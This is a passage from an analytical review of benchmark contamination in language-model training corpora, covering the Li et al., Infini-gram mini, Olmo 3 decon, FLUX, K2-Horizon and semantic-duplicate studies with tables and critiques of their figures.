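| Benchmark | Items | Found by Bing | Also in Common Crawl | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval | 1,346 | 45.9% | 45.8% | 5.1% | 40.6% |
| MMLU | 13,987 | 30.6% | 29.1% | 4.8% | 24.3% |
| ARC, harder part | 1,172 | 31.7% | 28.7% | 4.5% | 24.1% |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 16.8% | 12.4% | 0.5% | 12.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.6% | 1.6% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
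| Winogrande | 1,267 | 4.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 1.1% |

The three exam benchmarks have the highest rates. Li and colleagues chose them partly because their questions came from documents such as PDFs, which people often assume web crawlers miss. They attribute the high rates to people sharing and discussing exam questions on other sites. This also explains why 83% of the flagged MMLU questions appeared with their answers, although many of MMLU's original sources put questions and answers on separate pages.

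Because MMLU's matches are spread across many sites, it is hard to remove the benchmark from training data by excluding web addresses. Its first release came with a list of web pages for developers to exclude. Li and colleagues found that excluding those pages would have avoided only 1.5% of the flagged cases, and excluding the entire sites that hosted them would have avoided only 21%. HellaSwag's matches, by contrast, came mostly from a few sites.

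The study also reports rapid growth in contamination. For pages from 2017 to 2020, it flagged 9.7% of MMLU (8.7% in the 2023 version), compared with 29.1% in the table, which covers pages up to October 2023. Growth is plausible, but a search engine exaggerates it because Bing returns only pages in its current index. A search in 2023 would have missed any page that contained MMLU questions in 2018 and later disappeared. The HellaSwag figures are inconsistent. The study gives 8.3% both as the rate for the earlier period and as the increase since then, which would make a total of 16.6%, not 12.4%.

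### How the Llama models scored

Li and colleagues then compared the scores of 15 models on clean and flagged items. The next table shows the MMLU results for six of Meta's models, as percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Clean | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 34.3 | 33.7 | 32.2 |
| LLaMA 13B | 46.5 | 36.2 | 46.9 |
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 48.5 | 65.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.1 | 34.3 | 45.8 |
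| Llama 2 13B | 56.5 | 46.2 | 54.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 68.8 | 56.7 | 71.6 |

Models scored about the same on items that appear online with their answers as on clean items, with differences between −2.1 and +2.8 points. On items that appear without an answer, every model except LLaMA 7B scored at least eight points lower. Training on a question can hardly make it harder to answer, so these questions must differ in some other way. Li and colleagues suggest that nobody had posted a solution because the questions are unusually difficult.

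The mix of subjects is not the main reason, because Llama 2 70B scored lower on questions found without an answer than on clean questions in most subject groups. In science and mathematics, it scored 45.4% on questions found without an answer and 57.2% on clean ones. It also scored lower on questions found without an answer in the social sciences and in MMLU's miscellaneous group. It scored higher on them only in the humanities, with 74.2% compared with 65.8% on clean questions.

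If difficulty can lower a score by 12 points, it could also explain a gain of three, so the small advantage on answered questions is weak evidence of memorisation. As in the Llama 2 paper, the advantage is concentrated in the humanities, where the 70B model scored 79.3% on answered questions and 65.8% on clean ones.

The gains on the other two benchmarks look larger. Llama 2 70B scored 7.3 points higher on HellaSwag items found with their answers than on clean ones, and 11.1 points higher on ARC items found with theirs. However, the groups of items found with answers seem to be very small. The scores of all seven Llama and Llama 2 models in the study on these items are multiples of 1/110 for HellaSwag and 1/60 for ARC. This suggests groups of 110 and 60 items, although 8.3% of HellaSwag would be about 830 items. With groups that small, the HellaSwag gain is about two standard errors and the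 ARC gain is less than two.

The 2023 version also gives conflicting results for HellaSwag. In its main table, Llama 2 70B scores 77.3% on clean items and 84.5% on answered ones, but in an appendix table it scores 88.5% and 87.0%, a small loss instead of a gain. The 13B model's result also reverses, from a loss in the main table to a gain in the appendix. The 2024 version keeps the main figures and drops the appendix table. Its abstract also makes a stronger claim, that contamination can have a significant impact, whereas the 2023 abstract states that contamination does not necessarily raise scores.

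### The comparison with Meta's figures

Li and colleagues checked their method against the contamination rates in the Llama 2 paper, which they treat as the ground truth. The rates agree fairly well, at 8.3% and 8.4% for HellaSwag and 9.7% and 11% for MMLU. But the two methods use very different rules, so they may not have flagged the same items.

The score gains that Li and colleagues report appear to agree with Meta's only because they mistook Z values for percentages. They compare their HellaSwag gain of 7.29 percentage points with Meta's 7.42%, but in the Llama 2 paper 7.42 is the Z value of the "dirty" group, measured in standard deviations. Scores on Meta's "dirty" and "not dirty" items differed by 10.6 points. The 2.00% that Li and colleagues cite for MMLU is also a Z value, the absolute value of the one for the "clean" group.

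The C-Eval results are better evidence of memorisation because they compare different models on the same questions. Yi 6B, which was trained on Chinese as well as English, scored 67.2% on the clean questions and 81.2% on those found with their answers. Qwen 7B and Baichuan2 7B, also trained on both languages, scored 6.7 and 3.8 points higher on the questions found with answers. Mistral 7B, which Li and colleagues class as an English model, scored 1.1 points lower on them. If those questions were simply easier, Mistral should have scored higher on them too, at least to the extent that it could read them. Its overall score of about 47%, well above the 25% expected from guessing, suggests that it could read many of the questions.

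### The 50-character rule of *Infini-gram mini*

Xu and colleagues searched the text directly instead of using a search engine. Their index compresses the text to 44% of its original size and still allows searches for strings of any length. They used it to check 24 benchmarks against the Pile, Common Crawl's January 2025 crawl, and DCLM-baseline, a training corpus that the DataComp-LM project selected from about a decade of crawls.

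Like OpenAI's rule for GPT-4, theirs looks for strings of 50 characters, but instead of picking three at random, they try one starting at every word, as long as 50 characters remain. The item's score is the share of these strings that occur anywhere in the corpus:

η = (number of strings found) ÷ (number of strings tried)

Under the cut-offs from the Llama 2 paper, an item is "dirty" if η is at least 80%, "suspicious" if η is at least 20% but below 80%, and "clean" if η is below 20%. The contamination rates count only "dirty" items.

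The search is case-sensitive and keeps punctuation and spaces, so a small difference can change an item's label. The passage about the lighthouse at Carrow Point has 112 characters and yields 12 strings. If a web page has the whole passage except the comma after "1871", only four of the 12 strings match. The score falls from 100% to 33%, and the item changes from "dirty" to "suspicious". The invented question about the lighthouse has 52 characters and yields one string, so its score can only be 0% or 100%.

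The researchers checked the passage but not the question for reading benchmarks such as SQuAD and CoQA, and the question but not the answer for question-answering benchmarks. They searched at most 1,000 items per benchmark, so a rate near 28% has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

### Rates in three corpora

| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
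| SQuAD (passages) | 2.8% | 40.1% | 2.7% |
| ARC, harder part | 1.4% | 32.6% | 11.9% |
| ARC, easier part | 1.5% | 32.3% | 5.4% |
| MMLU | 13.2% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| CoQA (passages) | 8.0% | 18.4% | 7.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 5.9% | 16.2% | 7.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 10.8% | 15.6% | 14.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| GSM8K | 0.0% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| HellaSwag | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| HumanEval | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
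| Winogrande | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Most of the rates are highest in DCLM-baseline. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because it is larger than the single, unfiltered January crawl and is a high-quality selection from many years. Size alone can't explain the gap, because DCLM-baseline has less than twice as much text (16.7 terabytes compared with 9.1) but its rate for SQuAD is 15 times as high. Collecting pages over many years gives a corpus more chances to pick up each copy of a test item.

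Some of HellaSwag's text is present despite its zeros. In DCLM-baseline, 341 of the 1,000 sampled items are "suspicious", meaning that at least a fifth of each item's strings matched. The benchmark's text comes partly from WikiHow, and small differences in formatting between the web page and the benchmark would prevent some strings from matching but not others. CoQA also has many partial matches, with 38% of its passages "suspicious" and another 18% "dirty". ARC questions are mostly short and yield few strings, so their scores are usually near 0% or 100%. In the harder part of ARC, 341 questions are "dirty" and only four are "suspicious".

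These two "dirty" figures for the harder part of ARC, 34.1% (341 of 1,000) and 32.6%, come from different tables in the same paper. The tables also differ on GSM8K in the January crawl (7.6% and 5.5%). Different random samples may explain some of these differences, none of which changes the overall findings.

The two studies report similar contamination rates for several benchmarks. The rates from Bing and DCLM-baseline, respectively, are 29.1% and 27.7% for MMLU, 28.7% and 32.6% for the harder part of ARC, and 1.6% and 1.0% for CommonsenseQA. They differ on HellaSwag, with 12.4% in one study and zero in the other. METEOR can match text despite small changes in wording and formatting, while a case-sensitive search for exact strings cannot.

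### Matches with and without the answer

To find out whether the matching text revealed the answers to the flagged items, Xu and colleagues retrieved each item's rarest matching string with 400 characters of text on either side. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to sort the matches into four groups.

| What the surrounding text contains | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
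| Question and exact answer | 72.5% | 82.6% | 58.0% |
| Question and answer in other words | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Question without the answer | 18.1% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| Unrelated text (false positive) | 3.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

The columns add up to slightly less than 100%, which the paper doesn't explain. The false positives come from very short questions, such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which also appears in a web page's list of unrelated sentences.

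The method can undercount or overcount cases where the answer appears with the question. It can miss an answer key at the bottom of a page, which may be more than 400 characters away, or an answer that appears only in another copy of the question. For SQuAD, the flagged text is a passage, which always contains the answers to its questions, so the judge could count a plain Wikipedia paragraph as question and answer together.

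This second problem is too small to overturn the result. In the detailed counts, SQuAD and CoQA passages make up 493 of the 1,737 flagged items in DCLM-baseline. Even if the judge put all of them in the first group, about 76% of the remaining items would still appear with their exact answers. So for question-answering benchmarks, a nearly complete copy of a question on the web usually has the answer nearby. In GPT-3's training data, by contrast, the matches OpenAI found for SQuAD2 and DROP were passages without their questions.

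The examples in the paper show several ways for test items to reach the web:

- A quiz site has an MMLU question with its options in a different order.
- The site Art of Problem Solving publishes past problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which developers use as a benchmark.
- A blog post quotes a question from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with permission.
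- A research paper uses an OpenBookQA item to illustrate its method.
- A dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, reuses GSM8K questions with deliberately wrong solutions, to test whether models can spot the errors.

The last of these was the main source of GSM8K matches in the January crawl, which helps explain why so many matches there lack the correct answer. Training a model on this dataset would expose it to the test questions with wrong answers, which might even lower its score.

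### Large swings from one crawl to the next

The researchers publish updated rates on a website, the *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, which covers six monthly crawls from 2025. The final version of the paper reports an index of 83 terabytes. The table below shows nine of the 24 benchmarks. MATH-500 contains 500 problems from MATH, and MGSM contains 250 GSM8K test questions with translations into other languages.

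| Benchmark | January | February | March | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.7% | 33.0% | 10.1% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 8.5% |
| GSM8K | 5.0% | 0.8% | 6.9% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 7.3% |
| MGSM | 5.6% | 1.6% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 72.8% | 6.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 13.3% |
| MATH-500 | 0.6% | 7.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 8.2% |
| OpenBookQA | 14.6% | 30.2% | 13.2% | 13.4% | 13.2% | 12.2% |
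| SIQA | 0.2% | 4.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| MMLU | 13.5% | 9.0% | 12.1% | 11.5% | 11.7% | 9.2% |
| CoQA | 7.4% | 8.8% | 8.6% | 7.2% | 7.6% | 8.8% |

The rule was the same for all six crawls, so these differences come from the data. For AIME 2024, they also reflect the benchmark's size. With only 30 problems, each is worth 3.3 percentage points, so the rise from 6.7% to 40.0% means ten more problems. Sampling error can't explain the changes for SQuAD or GSM8K.

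This is partly because Common Crawl saves a different selection of pages each month. According to its statistics, the overlap in content between monthly crawls is about 1%, which is also the error of the estimate. This measure may count a page as new after even a minor edit, and so understate how much text recurs. But many pages really are different. Common Crawl's *June 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) reports 2.38 billion pages for that month, including 713 million at addresses that no earlier crawl had visited.

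Changes in which pages are crawled can make the rates jump only if a small number of pages contain a large part of a benchmark. The results for GSM8K and MGSM fit this explanation. In May, the search found about three quarters of each, as one would expect if the crawl included a copy of most of GSM8K's test set. In March, it found 35.6% of MGSM, or 89 questions, but only 6.9% of GSM8K. Those 89 questions would be 6.7% of the 1,319 in GSM8K's test set. A page with part of MGSM would therefore account for both March figures, provided that the search used MGSM's English questions.

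The rates for SQuAD, OpenBookQA, SIQA and MATH-500 also rose together in February and fell again in March. These benchmarks have little in common except that researchers use them to test models, so the most likely source is a site that hosts copies of many datasets. Wikipedia would not explain the rise for the other three benchmarks, but it could also be a source of SQuAD's passages, since a single Wikipedia article accounts for about 2% of SQuAD.

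MMLU's rate stayed between 9.0% and 13.5%. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that MMLU's questions are spread over many sites, since losing a few pages would then make little difference to the rate.

Xu and colleagues don't explain the swings. Liu (2025), in *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data*, cites the May figures for AIME 2024 and GSM8K as evidence that new benchmarks gradually become contaminated. AIME 2024 could not appear in corpora from before 2024, and its problems are online now. But the June figures, 13.3% and 7.3%, are far below those for May, and six months of these figures show no steady trend. The website's newest column is for June 2025, although Common Crawl has since released crawls up to at least July 2026.

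For a developer who combines several crawls, the highest rate matters more than the latest one, because an item that is "dirty" in one crawl remains "dirty" in the combined text. An unfiltered corpus of all six crawls would contain at least 74.2% of GSM8K and 33.0% of SQuAD's passages, even though GSM8K's rate is below 10% in five of the crawls and SQuAD's is below 10% in four.

### From web pages to inflated scores

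Xu and colleagues write that their results reveal a "dire evaluation crisis". They consider the rates in DCLM-baseline a strong sign that many recent scores overestimate what models can do on new questions. The Allen School (2026), the University of Washington computer science department where several of them work, writes more cautiously that contamination could lead to overestimates.

The study didn't test any models, and a training set differs greatly from the raw web crawl it is drawn from. Developers discard most of a crawl. C4's developers, for example, discarded about 89% of the tokens in their snapshot. Many developers also search for test items and remove them. A page containing most of GSM8K could easily fail a quality filter or match a decontamination list. Models whose training data ended before 2025 can't have learned anything from the 2025 crawls.

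These objections don't apply in the same way to the Pile and DCLM-baseline, which are finished training corpora. Developers have trained models on both, so a rate of 27.7% for MMLU describes text that those models may have been trained on. The effect on scores is still uncertain, because DataComp-LM's own check found similar MMLU scores with and without the flagged items.

How much a leaked item helps also depends on the training run. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, challenge the assumption that small-scale contamination makes a benchmark result invalid. They varied the size of the model, the total amount of training text and the number of times a test item appeared in training, up to 144. A web search records only that an item occurs somewhere in a crawl and measures none of these factors. η is the same whether the crawl has one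 copy or a thousand.

The rates may also underestimate exposure. The search misses copies with different capitals, punctuation or wording, and developers also train models on text that no single web crawl contains, such as code repositories, books and licensed material. Evidence that models do better on the flagged items than on equally difficult clean ones would make the case for a crisis much stronger. Li and colleagues' C-Eval results come closest, but they cover one benchmark and five models.

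## Olmo 3 and other recent open training sets

Developers of several recent open models have searched their training data for test items, deleted the matches, and reported what they deleted. These counts describe text that was collected but not used to train the finished models. The searches compare wording, so they miss text that restates a test item in different words.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its training data. Training had three stages. The first used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, about 97% of the total, mostly from the web. The second, called midtraining, used 100 billion tokens of selected text with many maths problems, programs and question-answer pairs. The third added 50 or 100 billion tokens with many long documents. The researchers concentrated on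 cleaning the last two stages because earlier studies suggest that models memorise most strongly near the end of training.

They removed text that matched any part of a benchmark, including its training set. For some benchmarks they also score models on the training questions, since a larger sample makes the scores less noisy.

### How decon scores a match

The institute built a tool called decon for this work. It is meant to find text that somebody copied from a benchmark and to ignore the source material that the benchmark's makers used. The GPT-3 rule could not separate the two, which is why it flagged over 90% of SQuAD2 and DROP. The tool works in five steps:

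1. Split each test item into a question, an answer and, if there is one, a passage.
2. Turn every n-gram of the items into a hash, a short numerical code, and store it with a list of the items that contain it. The default length is five tokens.
3. Look up n-grams at regular intervals in each training document. After a hit, extend the match in both directions, and drop a candidate item once 11 n-grams have failed to match.
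4. Calculate how much of the question the document contains, giving rare n-grams more weight.
5. Check whether the answer and the passage are nearby, combine the results into one score, and remove the document if the score reaches a cut-off.

The overlap in the fourth step is

overlap = (total weight of the question's n-grams found) ÷ (total weight of all the question's n-grams)

Stock phrases such as "which of the following" appear in many items, so they have little weight.

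In the final score, the question counts for 70%, the answer for 20% and the passage for 10%. If an item has no passage, the question counts for 75% and the answer for 25%. A question with fewer than 20 distinct n-grams loses part of its weight to the other components. Short items have to match more closely than long ones. The tool's settings suggest that a text of up to 20 tokens needs a perfect match, and that the requirement falls to 80% at 50 tokens. The formula in the paper applies this adjustment to the score instead of the required match, which would make long items harder to flag, so it is probably a mistake.

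If a corpus has the passage of the invented lighthouse item but not its question, the tool has no question to match and the item stays clean, although the GPT-3 rule would flag it. If a web page has the question but neither the answer nor the passage, it can score at most about 46%. Counting words as tokens, the 10-word question has six 5-grams, which cuts its weight from 70% to 70% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 6/20). For benchmarks with answers, the tool also requires the answer to appear near the question, so its counts are closer to input-and-label contamination than those of most earlier searches. However, its documentation describes a strong match with a long question as sufficient by itself.

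Ettinger and colleagues adjusted the rule after reading many of the matches. Their first version missed SQuAD2 because of a data preparation error, and it mishandled DROP, which has short questions and long passages. Without those manual checks, a low count for either benchmark could have been mistaken for evidence of a clean corpus.

### What decon found in Olmo 3's data

Much of the contamination came from datasets that other groups had published, especially Flan and Nemotron. Flan, which grew out of Google's FLAN model, uses templates to turn benchmark items into training examples. Some validation and test sets appeared in full in the midtraining data. Developers compare models on DROP's validation set because its test answers are not public, and Flan can include that set. For DROP alone, the researchers removed more than 60,000 training examples.

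They then tested the effect on scores by running the midtraining stage twice, once with the matching text and once without it.

| Benchmark | Effect of removing the matches |
|---|---|
| DROP | Substantially lower score |
| SQuAD | Substantially lower score; no inflation in an easier multiple-choice version, where both models were near the maximum |
| Minerva, a version of MATH | Substantially lower score |
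| GSM8K | Higher score, although the whole benchmark had been in the data |
| DeepSeek LeetCode, a set of programming problems | Score close to zero in both runs |

This is a better test than comparing a model's scores on flagged and clean items, because both runs are scored on the same questions, so difficulty cannot explain the gap. However, the removed text included training questions, so the lower DROP score could mean either that the model had lost memorised answers or merely that it had less practice with DROP's kind of question.

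GSM8K had a contamination rate of 100% but no gain in score, which agrees with a report from the developers of Marin, another open model. They attribute the lack of gain to formatting, since the leaked copies had a different layout from the one in the test.

### The FLUX search, counted two ways

Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (March 2026), in *FLUX*, used decon on a smaller corpus. FLUX is a procedure for turning Common Crawl pages into training text. They searched about 62 million documents (about 60 billion tokens) for items from nine benchmarks and removed 243 documents, a rate of 3.9 per million that they describe as negligible. They also report 517 "contaminated evaluation instances", 322 of them from MMLU.

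The next table gives their counts for seven of the benchmarks and two rates calculated from them. SIQA and OpenBookQA had one document and one instance each. The last column divides the number of instances by the size of the test or validation set that researchers usually use, which assumes that every instance is a different item from that set.

| Benchmark | Documents | Instances | Documents per million | Highest possible share of items |
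|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 117 | 322 | 1.9 | 2.3% |
| HellaSwag | 73 | 82 | 1.2 | 0.8% |
| ARC, harder part | 23 | 29 | 0.4 | 2.5% |
| ARC, easier part | 21 | 37 | 0.3 | 1.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 9 | 34 | 0.1 | 2.8% |
| PIQA | 7 | 8 | 0.1 | 0.4% |
| Winogrande | 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.2% |

For MMLU, about one document in 530,000 contains a match, but up to one question in 44 is affected, a rate about 12,000 times as high. The ranking of the benchmarks also changes. CommonsenseQA is near the bottom when ranked by documents but at the top when ranked by items, because its few matching documents contain almost four instances each.

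The 2.3% is a maximum because Gowtham and colleagues don't define "instance." It could mean a distinct test item or a pair of one document and one item, in which case a question found in ten documents counts ten times. Their table fits the second reading slightly better, because none of the nine benchmarks has fewer instances than documents. A count of pairs can never be lower than the number of documents, but a count of distinct items could be if one question appeared in many documents.

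If the instances are document-question pairs, they could in theory involve as few as three distinct MMLU questions, or 0.02% of the test set. An average of 2.75 instances per document means that at least one document has three questions, and the other 116 could repeat the same ones. The published counts therefore show only that the share is between 0.02% and 2.3%. Even the upper figure is far below the 28% to 29% that the web searches found for MMLU, but it comes from a much smaller corpus and a stricter rule.

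The per-document rate also depends on how much unrelated text the corpus contains. Adding another 62 million clean documents would halve the rate, but the corpus would still contain every leaked question. Developers can use the per-document rate to estimate how much text the filter will remove, but they need the per-item rate to measure how much of the test is compromised.

### Matches and documents in K2-Horizon

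*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) describes six open models with up to 375 billion parameters, four of which share a pretraining corpus of 22 trillion tokens. The team used decon with n-grams of eight tokens instead of five and removed documents that scored 0.85 or higher. If the team kept the tool's usual weights, a page with a question but no answer could score at most about 0.75, so the filter would not remove that page.

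The team removed 88,625 documents with 197,149 matches. These totals exclude another 12,616 matches in two datasets whose cleaning was unfinished. The table shows the results for eight of the benchmarks. HumanEval+ is a version of HumanEval with more tests, and GPQA Diamond is a subset of GPQA's questions.

| Benchmark | Matches | Documents | Matches per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 117,227 | 66,296 | 1.8 |
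| MMLU-Pro | 49,468 | 32,728 | 1.5 |
| ARC, easier part | 8,417 | 4,516 | 1.9 |
| ARC, harder part | 5,852 | 3,818 | 1.5 |
| GSM8K | 5,218 | 966 | 5.4 |
| MATH-500 | 1,619 | 1,462 | 1.1 |
| HumanEval+ | 353 | 341 | 1.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0 | 0 | – |

MMLU and MMLU-Pro account for 84.6% of the matches. At least 10,000 documents matched both, because the two counts add up to more than the number of documents removed.

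*K2-Horizon* defines a match as a pair of one document and one test item. The counts confirm that matches can't be distinct items, because MMLU has only 14,042 test questions and more than eight times as many matches. GSM8K also has more matches (5,218) than test questions (1,319). The figures don't include the number of distinct questions matched, so they can't be used to calculate a contamination rate per item. The definition also makes it more likely that the FLUX instances, which come from the same tool, are pairs.

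The rates per document are again very low, with a maximum of 0.026% in a dataset of worked reasoning and instructions. Of the 37 datasets that contained matches, only two have rates above 0.01%. About two thirds of the removed documents came from four sources, including public instruction data, which was also a major source of leaks in Olmo 3.

The team searched for items from 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which it reports results. Those 18 do not include SQuAD, DROP or HellaSwag, so the corpus may still contain their test items. Anyone who tests a K2-Horizon model on a benchmark outside the 18 needs a new search. The team notes that its method does not find paraphrased or translated items.

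### Rephrased items and n-gram filters

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a strong language model such as GPT-4 rewrite test questions without changing their meaning. In one GSM8K problem about ducks, "lay 16 eggs per day" became "produce 16 eggs each day". If a detection method still recognised the new version, the model rewrote the question again.

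The researchers trained Meta's models on the rewritten test sets. Llama 2 13B rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K. CodeLlama 13B, a related model for programming, rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, where GPT-4 scored 67.0%. The training, which included 16 passes through the MMLU questions, was far more concentrated than an accidental leak would be, so gains this large are possible but not typical.

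Yang and colleagues tested the filters on 100 pairs of original and rewritten questions and 100 random pairs, for three MMLU subjects and for HumanEval. A search for shared 10-grams recognised none of the rewritten items. This is partly because the rewriting procedure was designed to produce versions that a filter misses. The test shows that paraphrases can pass an n-gram filter, but it doesn't measure what share of natural paraphrases do.

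Their own method first uses an embedding model to convert each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then picks the training examples closest to each test item, and GPT-4 judges whether any of them is a rephrased version of that item. The next table shows the results on real datasets.

| Training data | Benchmark | Rephrased items found | Share of test items |
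|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack, 4 GB sample | HumanEval | 31 of 164 | 18.9% |
| StarCoder-Data, 2.4 GB sample | HumanEval | 26 of 164 | 15.9% |
| CodeExercise-Python | HumanEval | 26 of 164 | 15.9% |
| CodeAlpaca | HumanEval | 21 of 164 | 12.8% |
| RedPajama, 16 GB sample of GitHub code | HumanEval | 14 of 164 | 8.5% |
| Evol-Instruct-Code | HumanEval | 13 of 164 | 7.9% |
| Rosetta Code | HumanEval | 4 of 164 | 2.4% |
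| FLAN CoT | MMLU | 76 of 14,042 | 0.5% |
| WizardLM-Evol-Instruct | MMLU | 75 of 14,042 | 0.5% |

These rates count distinct test items, so matches can be reported as a share of either the training data or the benchmark, without the doubt over FLUX. The RedPajama sample has 1.6 million training examples, so its 14 matches are only about nine per million examples, but they make up 8.5% of HumanEval.

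An OpenAI model generated the 20,000 examples in CodeAlpaca, which shows that rephrased items can enter a dataset even if nobody copied the benchmark. HumanEval problems are also simple enough for people to write similar ones independently. One of them is to add the numbers from 1 to n.

Yang and colleagues were unsure how similar a training problem must be to a test problem to count as contamination. In one pair of GSM8K problems, the training and test versions have the same structure but different names and numbers. Developers now produce such problems on purpose. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues generated 100 new problems similar to each of the 7,500 in MATH's training set. In a short training run, the resulting text raised the MATH score by 13.2 points and the GSM8K score by 13.9. An n-gram filter would remove almost none of this text, and the developers regard it as ordinary training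 data.

### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) searches Olmo 3's data by meaning. The search covers a random 1% of the pretraining and midtraining data and all the data from the later stages that turn the model into an assistant. The paper counts a training text as a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the text is enough to solve the item. This definition covers more than paraphrases, because it includes more general tasks that need the same method.

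For MBPP and Codeforces, the researchers compared the embeddings of each test item with those of the training texts. They took either the 100 nearest texts or 100 random texts from the closest 0.1% in each of five datasets. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged each pair, and the larger Gemini 3 Pro checked the pairs Flash marked as duplicates. The researchers inspected the closest matches by hand for ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, and for the 250 murder mysteries in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about long stories.

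| Benchmark | Items with a semantic duplicate | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP, short Python tasks | 100% | Not reported separately |
| Codeforces, contest programming problems | 75.9% | Not reported separately |
| ZebraLogic | Few | At least 49.5% of items |
| MuSR | None found | None found |

The ZebraLogic copies were in the data for the last training stage, and the Olmo team has since corrected the error. Another version of the study, *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026), reports a share of 70%, which seems to apply only to the larger puzzles.

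Spiesberger and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, because they searched only a sample of the pretraining data and the judge missed some duplicates. On 190 pairs they had labelled by hand, the judge missed 30.4% of one type of Codeforces duplicate, but it also wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. An item needs only one accepted match out of hundreds to be flagged, so these false matches add up. With 100 unrelated candidates per item, a judge that is wrong 1% of the time would flag 63% of items (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The second check lowers this risk, but the researchers don't report by how much.

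The judge's errors hardly matter for MBPP, since it accepted about 40% of the sampled pairs, far more than those errors could explain. The Codeforces figure is less certain because only 28.4% of the problems had a duplicate as their closest match, and the rate grew as the researchers looked at more candidates.

The 100% for MBPP is also less alarming than it seems, because a corpus with a lot of Python code will contain solutions to common exercises even if nobody who wrote them had heard of MBPP. One MBPP task, for example, is to flatten a nested list, which many tutorials and programs do.

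N-gram filters caught few of these texts. Olmo 3's filter caught 5.8% of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.1% of the MBPP ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 rule caught 6.1% and 0.1%, and all the tested methods together caught 10.9% and 0.6%. The comparison somewhat understates what Olmo 3's filter can catch, because the Olmo team had already run it on the midtraining data and deleted the matches.

Some methods of selecting training data may even add semantic duplicates. FLUX's classifier favours web pages whose embeddings are close to those of training questions from the nine benchmarks on which Gowtham and colleagues test their models. Their decontamination step removes copied wording but not pages with similar content.

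### Whether semantic duplicates raise scores

Spiesberger and colleagues split three of the benchmarks in half and trained Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter assistant model on versions of one half, with worked reasoning from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on the original items from both halves. "Seen" means the half that was used in training in some form. The last column shows results after training on texts that have similar embeddings but are not duplicates. All figures are percentages of correct answers, and a range covers several versions of the data.

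| Benchmark | Before training | Exact copies, seen / unseen | Semantic duplicates, seen / unseen | Similar texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 85.7–87.5 / 86.0–87.9 | 65.3–68.6 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 28.0–39.2 / 28.4–36.8 | 22.9 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 | 48.8 |

The effect depends heavily on the benchmark. Semantic duplicates raised the MuSR score by about 20 points but did little to raise the ZebraLogic score, which one version lowered by more than eight points. The 7.2-point gain on the unseen half of MBPP is only about 1.5 standard errors.

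On MuSR, the model improved as much on the unseen half as on the seen half, so it had learned how to solve this type of puzzle and not just the answers. Spiesberger and colleagues call such gains shallow generalisation if they do not carry over to related benchmarks. The MuSR-trained model did not improve on TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, but it scored near chance there before and after training, so that test could hardly have detected a small improvement. Training on MBPP duplicates raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like real progress in programming.

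This result shows that the estimated performance gain, which is a model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the clean subset, can miss contamination that raises both scores. In one MuSR run, the model scored 85.8% on the seen half and 86.2% on the unseen half. With half of the items flagged, the estimated gain would be 0.5 × (85.8 − 86.2), or −0.2 points, although the duplicates had raised the score on both halves by about 20 points.

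In a second experiment with less contamination, the researchers trained three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the training with 500 of those examples replaced by semantic duplicates of 125 MuSR items, four for each. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models scored 13 to 17 points higher than the clean ones on the seen items and 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen ones. For Olmo 3, part of the difference on unseen items arose because the clean model's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes.

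Spiesberger and colleagues call four duplicates per 10,000 examples the natural rate, but they derived it from MBPP, where about 40% of the closest 0.1% of texts were duplicates. They found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data, so its natural rate there appears to be close to zero. Duplicating each of 125 items at the MBPP rate also makes murder mysteries 5% of the training data, which is far from an ordinary mixture. The experiment shows that a modest number of targeted examples can raise a score, but not that semantic duplicates have inflated Olmo 3's published results by ten points.

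### Knowledge questions

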